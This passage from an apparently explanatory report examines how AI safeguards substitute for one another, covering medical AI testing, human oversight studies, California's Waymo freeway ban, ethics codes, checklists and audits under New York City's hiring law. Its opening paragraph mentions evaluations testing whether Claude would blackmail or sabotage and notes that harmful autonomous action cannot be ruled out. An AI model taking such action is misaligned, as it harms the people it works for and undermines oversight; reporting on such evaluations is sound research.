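Engineers can also look for such changes in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values Claude expressed across models and languages in 300,000 real conversations. Some differences may be acceptable, since the constitution calls for judgement that fits the context, and someone still has to decide which ones are. Such a sample may also miss rare failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that they can't rule out situations in which it would take harmful action on its own.

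## When does one safeguard stand in for another?

No method yet guarantees faithful explanations or robust performance, so organisations often use one safeguard to make up for the lack of another. A bank that can't explain its loan model's refusals might point to the model's test results. If it hasn't tested the model thoroughly, it might show loan officers the reasons behind each score and rely on them to catch mistakes, or use the model only for small loans. Any of these could be sensible, but a substitute can also reassure a regulator without doing the job of the safeguard it replaces.

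### Testing in place of explanation

Medicine offers the strongest case for relying on tests. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one that nobody can explain. Doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. A doctor's own judgement can be just as opaque. When she adjusts a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, she may not know which facts influenced her or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.

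London added that treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed cancer and died more often than the control group.

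He did not want hospitals to trust a system just because it had once scored well. Developers should specify the exact task it is for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. They should then test it on several datasets, compare it with current practice in a trial and keep checking its accuracy in use.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weaknesses of explanation methods. Suppose a system detects pneumonia on an X-ray and highlights part of the lung. The highlight doesn't show the doctor whether the model responded to a cloudy patch or to some trace of how the hospital took the picture. She will probably assume that the model used the feature she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation as the way to justify trust in a system, and saw explanations mainly as a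 tool for developers and auditors. Ghassemi's research also suggests that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

*To explain or not to explain?* points out that even a correct explanation can mislead a doctor who takes a correlation for a cause. Rich Caruana and colleagues give a well-known example from their study of models that predicted deaths from pneumonia. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records rated them as low-risk, and a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have sent them home. Caruana's team preferred a model that people could read and correct. London replied that the prediction was accurate for patients who received standard care,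 and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision.

He was right about the prediction, but ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger. Tested on more records of the same kind, the model would have scored well for rating asthma patients as low-risk, because they did survive more often. A trial in which the model influenced treatment could have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk. Someone reading the model's rules could notice it beforehand. Because testing and explanation find different faults, there is good reason to use both on a system whose errors could kill someone.

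Post-hoc explanations have defenders in medicine too. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that these explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions, even though they may not reproduce a model's exact reasoning. Several experiments, described below, have tested the claim about accuracy.

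Even from the best tests, a person can't learn why her own case was decided as it was. In the normal year described earlier, the loan model was right about 94% of 1,000 borrowers, but 40 of the 80 people it would have refused would have repaid. A refused applicant therefore has an even chance of being a reliable borrower, and she can't tell from the accuracy figure whether she is one. She also can't use the tests to find a mistake in her file, but a letter giving the reasons for the refusal might reveal it.

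Lending also differs from medicine in ways that weaken the comparison. Doctors and patients usually both want an accurate diagnosis, and doctors can order another test or see whether a treatment works. A bank and an applicant have partly opposed interests, and the bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A patient may reasonably accept a well-tested system that no one can explain, but an applicant who accepts one loses her main way of correcting a mistake. Some patients are in the applicant's position, such as those whose insurer uses AI to decide whether to pay for their treatment.

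### Explanations in place of reliability

Explanations could compensate for an unreliable model if they helped people notice its mistakes. The AI Act's rules on human oversight are partly based on the hope that they will, but the experiments provide little evidence that they do.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied facts such as floor area and the number of bathrooms by fixed weights and added up the results. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, and the model used either two facts or eight. The predictions were the same whether or not people saw the weights, so only the presentation could explain a difference in behaviour.

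People who saw the simple model's two weights were better at guessing what it would predict, so they evidently understood it. But they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who didn't see them.

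This probably happened because the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people a note saying an apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with access to the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. A bank could borrow both ideas without having to explain its model, by flagging unusual applications and asking loan officers for their own view before they see the score.

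Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many earlier experiments, explanations seemed to help because they brought people closer to the accuracy of a much better model, but the model alone would have done better still. In one study of loan defaults, people and the model together scored 0.68 on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the model alone scored 1.

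The study used tasks in which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a real chance to correct the other. The 1,626 participants, about 100 in each final group, were online workers who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, they reached 89%. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Replacing the automatic highlights with ones chosen by a human expert made no significant difference either.

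The averages hid a change in behaviour on the beer reviews and logic questions. Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 42 of 50 reviews. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of its right answers by 2 percentage points, they gain 0.84 correct decisions on average. If it also raises their acceptance of the 8 wrong answers by 10 percentage points, they lose 0.8. Total accuracy hardly changes, but reviewers accept more of the mistakes they are there to catch.

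Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations of its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The table adds three results that Bansal and colleagues and a later review take from other experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
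|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Beer reviews, with the AI's confidence | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

In these examples, people improved on the AI's results when they were about as good at the task or better. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the review, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation:

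$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score together}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If the better one averaged 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the pair would average about 77.7. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence had a significant effect on the results.

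Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, a review that AI agents carry out and update automatically. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The agents could have misread some studies. A second AI agent found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, but that sample was small, and so were the researchers' own checks.

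In the update, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations than when it didn't. This seems to contradict the 2024 review, but the newer systems usually give explanations in ordinary language, which may be easier to use than a chart of weights. The result doesn't show that people caught more errors. If an AI is better than the person using it, anything that persuades the person to agree more often will raise their average score, even if they accept more of its mistakes. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

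*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its output, which makes it even less useful for spotting the model's errors.

### A human reviewer in place of reliability

Governments often approve a doubtful system on condition that a person can overrule it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that include such conditions. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies requires.

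A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding someone who approves everything. Giving officials real discretion to overrule the system is a more substantial safeguard, but they often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, overruling recommendations to release defendants and detaining more people as a result. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

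Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are usually supposed to understand the algorithm, be free to overrule it and avoid relying on it too much. Green cites evidence that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that people still defer to machines after training and explicit instructions to check them. This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to enable supervisors to stay aware of that tendency, because a loan officer can be aware of it and still defer to the score.

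Green's more original claim is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that estimates the likelihood of rearrest, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence and needs a safeguard that works if it does. The arrangement also shifts blame. If a welfare office's algorithm wrongly stops someone's benefits, the office can hold the caseworker responsible for not noticing, even though its managers chose the algorithm.

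There is some evidence in favor of human review. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improves people's performance on average, so a bank that must have a loan officer decide anyway may do well to give her a model. The model would then be a safeguard against the officer's mistakes, but there is much less evidence that she would be a good safeguard against the model's mistakes.

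It is harder to test whether oversight rules make governments adopt systems they would otherwise reject. Nobody knows how the Wisconsin court would have ruled if judges had no discretion, though its reasoning suggests their discretion mattered a great deal.

Human review also has purposes that experiments on accuracy don't measure. A loan officer can listen to an applicant explain that their debts came from an illness, even if the form has no field for this. Listening may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve predictions, but it doesn't make the model more reliable, and the bank shouldn't treat it as if it did.

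Green would require agencies to prove that human oversight works rather than assume it. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and provide evidence that people could oversee it in the way proposed. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would be slow if every small change needed a new vote, but the delay seems reasonable for decisions such as sentencing.

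### Limits on use in place of robustness

A regulator can also keep a system out of situations it handles badly. California did this with Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2026.

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. In its own published analyses, Waymo reports roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than its benchmarks for human drivers. The company has an interest in that result, and the figure depends on which human drivers it chooses for comparison, but the difference is large enough that a somewhat different comparison would probably not reverse it.

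On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban covers both driverless testing and the commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

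Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, although California's order didn't require that. It had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was its second freeway pause of the year.

The crash analyses and the ban don't contradict each other. A count of injury crashes leaves out any incident in which nobody is hurt, such as a car entering a closure without hitting anyone. Even a serious weakness in construction closures might barely affect the total. Suppose closures make up one mile in 10,000 and Waymo's cars have ten times the human crash rate there, but 20% of the human rate everywhere else. Their overall rate would be:

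$$0.9999\times 0.20+0.0001\times 10\approx 0.201$$

The company could still report 79.9% fewer injury crashes, but that would give a worker in a road closure no reason to feel reassured.

The DMV judged the cars by what they did on the road, without needing to know how their software interprets a line of cones or having to wait for someone to get hurt. For a regulator with few AI specialists, this is a great advantage over a rule that depends on understanding the model.

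Explaining the failures becomes more important when Waymo wants the ban lifted. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the restriction as temporary, and Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reports that it will remain until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems. Engineers will have to find out whether the cars failed to see the barriers, relied on an outdated map or misunderstood what the barriers meant, because each fault needs a different repair. The DMV can then judge the repair by how the cars behave in realistic road closures.

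A freeway ban is workable because a car can easily detect whether it is on a freeway. An order to avoid unexpected closures would have achieved little, since the cars had already failed to respond properly to them. The ban therefore had to cover more than the situations the cars handled badly, and passengers lost many freeway journeys that would have gone well.

The ban removes the danger on freeways at once, but it doesn't make the cars more robust. City streets also have roadworks and police directing traffic, so some of the risk probably remains, though usually at lower speeds. The ban could increase injuries overall if people switch to human drivers and the reduction that Waymo reports held on freeways. But that reduction is an average over all roads, and most of Waymo's areas had no freeway service, so it can't establish whether the reduction held there. The DMV's caution seems reasonable,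 because a single crash into a work crew at freeway speed could kill several people who never chose to take the risk.

### When is a substitute good enough?

None of these sources gives a general rule for when one safeguard can replace another. The cases suggest three conditions, which are this report's synthesis and have no legal status. A substitute should serve the same purpose as the safeguard it replaces, it should not fail in the same cases as the system it protects against, and someone should be able to measure whether it works.

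Whether one safeguard can stand in for another depends first on its purpose, because a good result on the wrong question doesn't help. Test results can show a regulator that a loan model is accurate, but they don't help an applicant contest her refusal. An explanation of the refusal may help her, but it doesn't protect the bank in a recession.

Bansal and colleagues note that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model may still help if her errors are independent of the model's, because she can spot mistakes it makes. Suppose a loan officer reviews the 80 refusals from the normal year without seeing the scores, and judges 70% of them correctly. She would approve 28 of the 40 reliable borrowers and 12 of the 40 defaulters. An officer who overturned half of the refusals at random would, on average, approve 20 of each.

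| Process | Reliable borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 20 | 94.0% |
| Officer who judges 70% of refusals correctly | 12 | 32 | 95.6% |
| Officer who overturns half at random | 20 | 40 | 94.0% |

An officer who always deferred to the model would leave the first row unchanged. The careful officer improves accuracy, but the bank might still lose money if 12 additional defaults cost more than 28 good loans earn.

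Both officers in the table overturn 40 refusals, so their identical override rates can't show whether either is using good judgement or guessing, even though some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with a machine as a sign of meaningful oversight. The bank could instead mix old applications with known outcomes into the officers' files, give some of them false scores, and count how many of these errors each officer catches. A record that an officer reviewed every file would not be evidence that she catches errors.

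The conditions give different answers for four substitutes that a bank might consider:

| Substitute | Same purpose? | Independent of the model's errors? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results instead of reasons for a refusal | No, an average doesn't help someone contest a decision | Partly, since new data can expose faults but not a mistake in one person's file | Yes |
| Explanations for loan officers instead of a more robust model | Only if officers catch more errors with them | Usually not, because the explanation uses the same data as the model | Yes, with planted errors |
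| Review of refusals instead of a more accurate model | Yes for wrongly refused applicants, no for defaulters the model approves | Only if officers judge before they see the score | Yes, with old applications |
| A limit on loan size instead of robustness in a recession | Partly, since it limits the bank's losses but doesn't help applicants | Yes, if a simple rule outside the model enforces it | Yes |

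The AI Act lists transparency, human oversight and robustness as separate duties, so a provider can't skip one because it has done well on another. The provider has more freedom over the level of each, since the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, and what is appropriate may depend on what the rest of the system does.

A reasonable design would let the loan model approve small loans by itself and send every refusal to an officer who hasn't seen the score. In a normal year, officers would review 80 of every 1,000 applications. In a recession, however, the model would approve 60 future defaulters instead of 20, and no officer would look at them. The bank could cap the total the model may lend each month, which would work even if nobody noticed the recession in time. Applicants the officer also refused would still need to know why.

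## Do principles and checklists change how AI is built?

Ethics principles, codes of conduct and checklists are meant to persuade companies to take precautions even when no law requires them. A bank, for example, might have officers review refusals without seeing the model's score, which costs money, and test whether they catch the model's errors, which costs more. Experiments, interviews and a New York City hiring law provide some evidence on whether such persuasion works. Most of it is discouraging, but deaths once fell by almost half at hospitals that adopted a surgical checklist, so checklists can be useful.

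### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The best-known argument against relying on principles compares AI development with medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) observed that AI ethics had settled on principles much like the four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. He argued that AI development lacks four things that help such principles work in medicine.

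Doctors and patients broadly want the same outcome, and doctors have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put their patients' interests first, whereas an AI company owes its main duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has professional norms that it has revised after its worst failures. For example, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that left men with syphilis untreated.

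Hospitals also have established ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees that assess difficult cases. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away her licence. A computing association can do no more than expel an engineer, who can carry on working because most countries don't require a licence.

| Support | AI development in 2019 | AI development in late 2026 |
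|---|---|---|
| Common aims | Companies owe their main duty to shareholders | Much the same |
| Professional norms | Short, general codes and little shared history | Still no general licence, but leading developers now usually publish system cards and safety frameworks |
| Proven methods | Tools tried mostly in universities | Useful tests for some properties, but no agreed level of faithfulness or robustness |
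| Accountability | Few penalties outside data protection law | Binding laws in the EU and several US states, though most of the EU's high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

Accountability has changed most. Mittelstadt thought stronger accountability mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, but five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, with duties based on the seven requirements from the EU's expert group. Principles may therefore have affected AI more by influencing legislators than by persuading engineers. Mittelstadt had written that a principled approach could be considered successful if it produced a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties to users and the people whose data AI systems process. The Act is a unified framework, but it doesn't require the provider of the loan model to put applicants' interests before its own.

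Engineers can test robustness and faithfulness to some extent, but the only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, covers a company's procedures. The think tank Chatham House doubts that technical methods can ever be enough, because data only captures past patterns and perhaps no finite amount of testing can reveal every way a system can fail. It also suggests that explainable high-performance AI could be mathematically impossible. That seems too strong, since researchers have already explained parts of what large models do. Imperfect methods can still reveal serious faults, so their limits don't justify a company using none.

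Mittelstadt also argued that general words hide disagreement. Two bank directors might both support fairness, while one wants the model to reject the same share of male and female applicants and the other wants it to apply the same risk limit to everyone. If men and women have different default rates, these rules usually lead to different decisions. The directors may discover their disagreement only when an engineer asks which rule to build, or the engineer may choose one without asking.

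### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code affected the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is one of the largest professional bodies in computing.

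Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that it was built on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". The code made no statistically significant difference to the choices of students or professionals in any situation.

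One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software kept a car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that these numbers of people were willing to write software that evades a test:

| Group | Saw the ACM code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

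The professionals who saw the code were slightly more willing to cheat, though chance could easily explain the difference. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because with about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference on a single question only if the gap was roughly 27 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, and nobody in either group risked a job or a lawsuit. The result is good evidence that showing people a code once has no large effect, but weaker evidence about a code that a company teaches and enforces.

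Knowledge of a real case may have mattered more. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The 19 may already have been more interested in ethics. Still, a story about engineers whose software led to illegal pollution and enormous costs is more specific than an instruction to avoid harm.

Research on codes of ethics in other fields is mixed. Several experiments that McNamara and colleagues cite found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while two found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference. It found that having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless the company made it part of its culture and actively enforced it.

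*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes also fail to guide engineers in uncertain situations. For example, an engineer deciding whether a loan model may use postcodes is unlikely to find the answer in a general code, even if she wants to follow it.

### What practitioners report

Interviews and surveys give a better picture of ordinary work, although people may describe their own conduct too favourably. For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 AI practitioners and interviewed six. Of the survey respondents, 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically. But when asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% chose privacy and security, the most common answer, and only 7% chose autonomy or solidarity.

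Morley and colleagues concluded that practitioners applied ethical principles mainly because of the law. Companies have to pay for data protection, but their staff struggle to justify other ethical work that brings no clear return. That conclusion is partly interpretation, since the benefit of ethical design that respondents named most often was a better social impact, at 46%.

It was also unclear who should act. Only 13% of respondents thought executives should share responsibility for ethical design. Fewer than two thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen or that they had enough time to consider the ethics of their work. One interviewee found AI ethics "tick-boxy". Another wanted to do the right thing, but said "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Several preferred enforceable standards, as long as people could act on them.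 The sample was small and all the interviewees worked in the UK, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and contestability, people's ability to challenge a system's use or output, in only eight. The interviewees often valued explanations as a way to win the trust of clients and users. One example of contestability was a doctor's power to overrule a system, which doesn't give the patient any way to challenge it.

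Some interviewees had made choices that fit the principles. One team chose an explainable model over a slightly more accurate one whose reasoning would have been harder to convey. An engineer considered how a system could fail safely while still building it, and another interviewee warned that pushing for accuracy could make a system too complex to be robust. But these choices are hard to attribute to published principles. The participant who described the explainable model also recalled that nobody at a first meeting asked how well the algorithm predicted, because the stakeholders wanted to see the risk profile behind each score. The team may have chosen an explainable model simply because its users wanted one.

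The interviews also showed that developers may have little influence over a system after they deliver it. One client agreed on the criteria for a system's recommendations, then ignored the recommendations and used other criteria to make its decisions. Another participant warned that users might not respect the cautions attached to a model. A developer can't do much about either problem by adopting principles unless the deployer accepts them too.

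Newer research describes similar difficulties. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues reported that people whose job was to promote responsible AI in technology companies struggled to get attention from teams rushing to launch products, had few ways to measure their own success, and lost progress when their companies reorganised. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that ethics frameworks often lack guidance that software practitioners can act on. The interview studies don't compare the same teams before and after a company adopts principles, so they can't show how much the principles changed the teams' work.

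### What does a truthful "yes" prove?

Checklists are meant to supply the practical guidance that principles lack. ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list, turns the group's seven requirements into questions. The group recommended that people from several disciplines answer them together and focus on the questions relevant to their system.

The short part on explainability has two questions: whether the team has explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it keeps surveying them to check that they understand. The part on robustness is longer and covers attacks, safety, accuracy and reliability. The table shows five of the questions, paraphrased and applied to the loan model.

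| ALTAI asks whether the team has | The provider could truthfully say "yes" after | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Explained decisions to users | Giving loan officers a SHAP chart with each score | Whether the chart is faithful, and whether refused applicants get any reasons |
| Surveyed users on whether they understand | Sending officers a regular questionnaire | How many understood, and whether the explanation was true |
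| Taken measures against possible attacks | Limiting how often one person can apply | Whether applicants can still gain approval by splitting a debt |
| Attacked the system to find weaknesses | Asking its own engineers to try for an afternoon | How hard they tried and what they found |
| Set up a way to monitor accuracy | Recording the share of correct predictions each month | How far accuracy may fall before someone acts |

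All the answers could be honest, and they would show that the provider had at least considered explanations and attacks. A team that has to answer "no" may also discover something it forgot. But the same five answers could describe a model that is almost impossible to game or one that most applicants likely to default could fool. To tell which, a bank or supervisor would need the test results.

Researchers continue to develop such lists. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on questions for providers of recruitment software. They based the questions on Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its annex on technical documentation. Their example is a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

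Punzi and colleagues want their toolkit's questions to prompt critical reflection and help providers collect evidence. However, a provider may be unable to get the necessary technical information from the language model's developer, and would then have to answer some questions truthfully with "we don't know". That answer could be useful if it led the provider to demand the information or choose a different model, but a provider in a hurry might just record the gap. They illustrate the toolkit with a simplified example and leave empirical evaluation to future work.

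### How checklists go wrong

The ALTAI table illustrates the most common criticism of checklists, that they record effort instead of results. Recording effort can be reasonable when a new loan model has no results from real use yet, since a record of careful testing is better than nothing. It becomes a problem when a supervisor treats that record as a good result.

A single list also has to cover very different systems. Morley and colleagues point out that leaving race out of the data might reduce discrimination in a credit model, whereas a medical model may need it to be accurate. A list that rewarded every team for removing such data could make a medical system less accurate. It could also give a bank false confidence, because postcodes may reveal much the same information. More general questions can fit every system, but the answers are weaker evidence about each one.

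The people who complete a checklist usually have an interest in the answers. If a provider admits that it hasn't tested its system under recession conditions, the admission may delay its product, and a claimant might later use it in court. Outside auditors are more independent, but the company often chooses and pays them. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, notes that air-quality researchers have found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors.

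Even people who answer honestly can contribute to symbolic compliance, in which a company appears to obey a rule without serving its purpose. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do. Many set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. The staff who ran them could be sincere, but in work published from 1992 onwards, Edelman argued that these structures often had little effect on how managers treated people, and that courts gradually came to accept them as evidence of fair treatment.

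Something similar could happen under the AI Act, because companies are writing their procedures before any harmonised standard defines an "appropriate" level of robustness. If supervisors base their idea of normal compliance on those procedures, well-organised documentation could become the legal test in practice.

Edelman's work is consistent with some procedures being effective. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Programmes that made particular people responsible for progress led to the broadest increases in the diversity of managers, while training and evaluations of managers were the least effective. A bank might similarly prevent more false refusal letters by making one person accountable for them than by training all its engineers in ethics.

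Ethics washing is more deliberate, since a company uses ethical language to deflect criticism without changing much. According to Mittelstadt, critics thought many industry initiatives were meant to delay regulation, a view he found difficult to dismiss. Such motives are hard to prove, because a company that sincerely wants to improve may publish much the same principles as one that doesn't.

A checklist can also hide conflicts between its items, since a provider could truthfully answer "yes" to questions about both robustness and explanations even if improving one had made the other worse.

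### A legal test in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is evidence of what happens when a law relies mainly on a published document. It concerns discrimination in hiring, not explainability or robustness, but it raises many of the same problems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates of the tool's use.

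Auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

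For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was only 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition.

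An employer without a report might have no such tool, have decided its tool was exempt, or be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated the 0.8 rule of thumb. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law but had not published it. Employers could have a financial reason to withhold a poor result, even though doing so breaks the law. Publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which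 is at most about $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers evidently didn't hide every poor result. But many audits were of little use. Some auditors had used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores, which can't show how a tool treats real people, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

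Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the employer doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 45 of 150 women, for a ratio of 0.6. If it advanced them, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such extremes for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this worst case is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

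One auditor nevertheless reported that a tool had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect.

The city did little to correct these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same documents. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's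 technology office.

The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to ask for demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that is generally more aggressive and has more money and staff. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The law could therefore work better than it did in its first two years.

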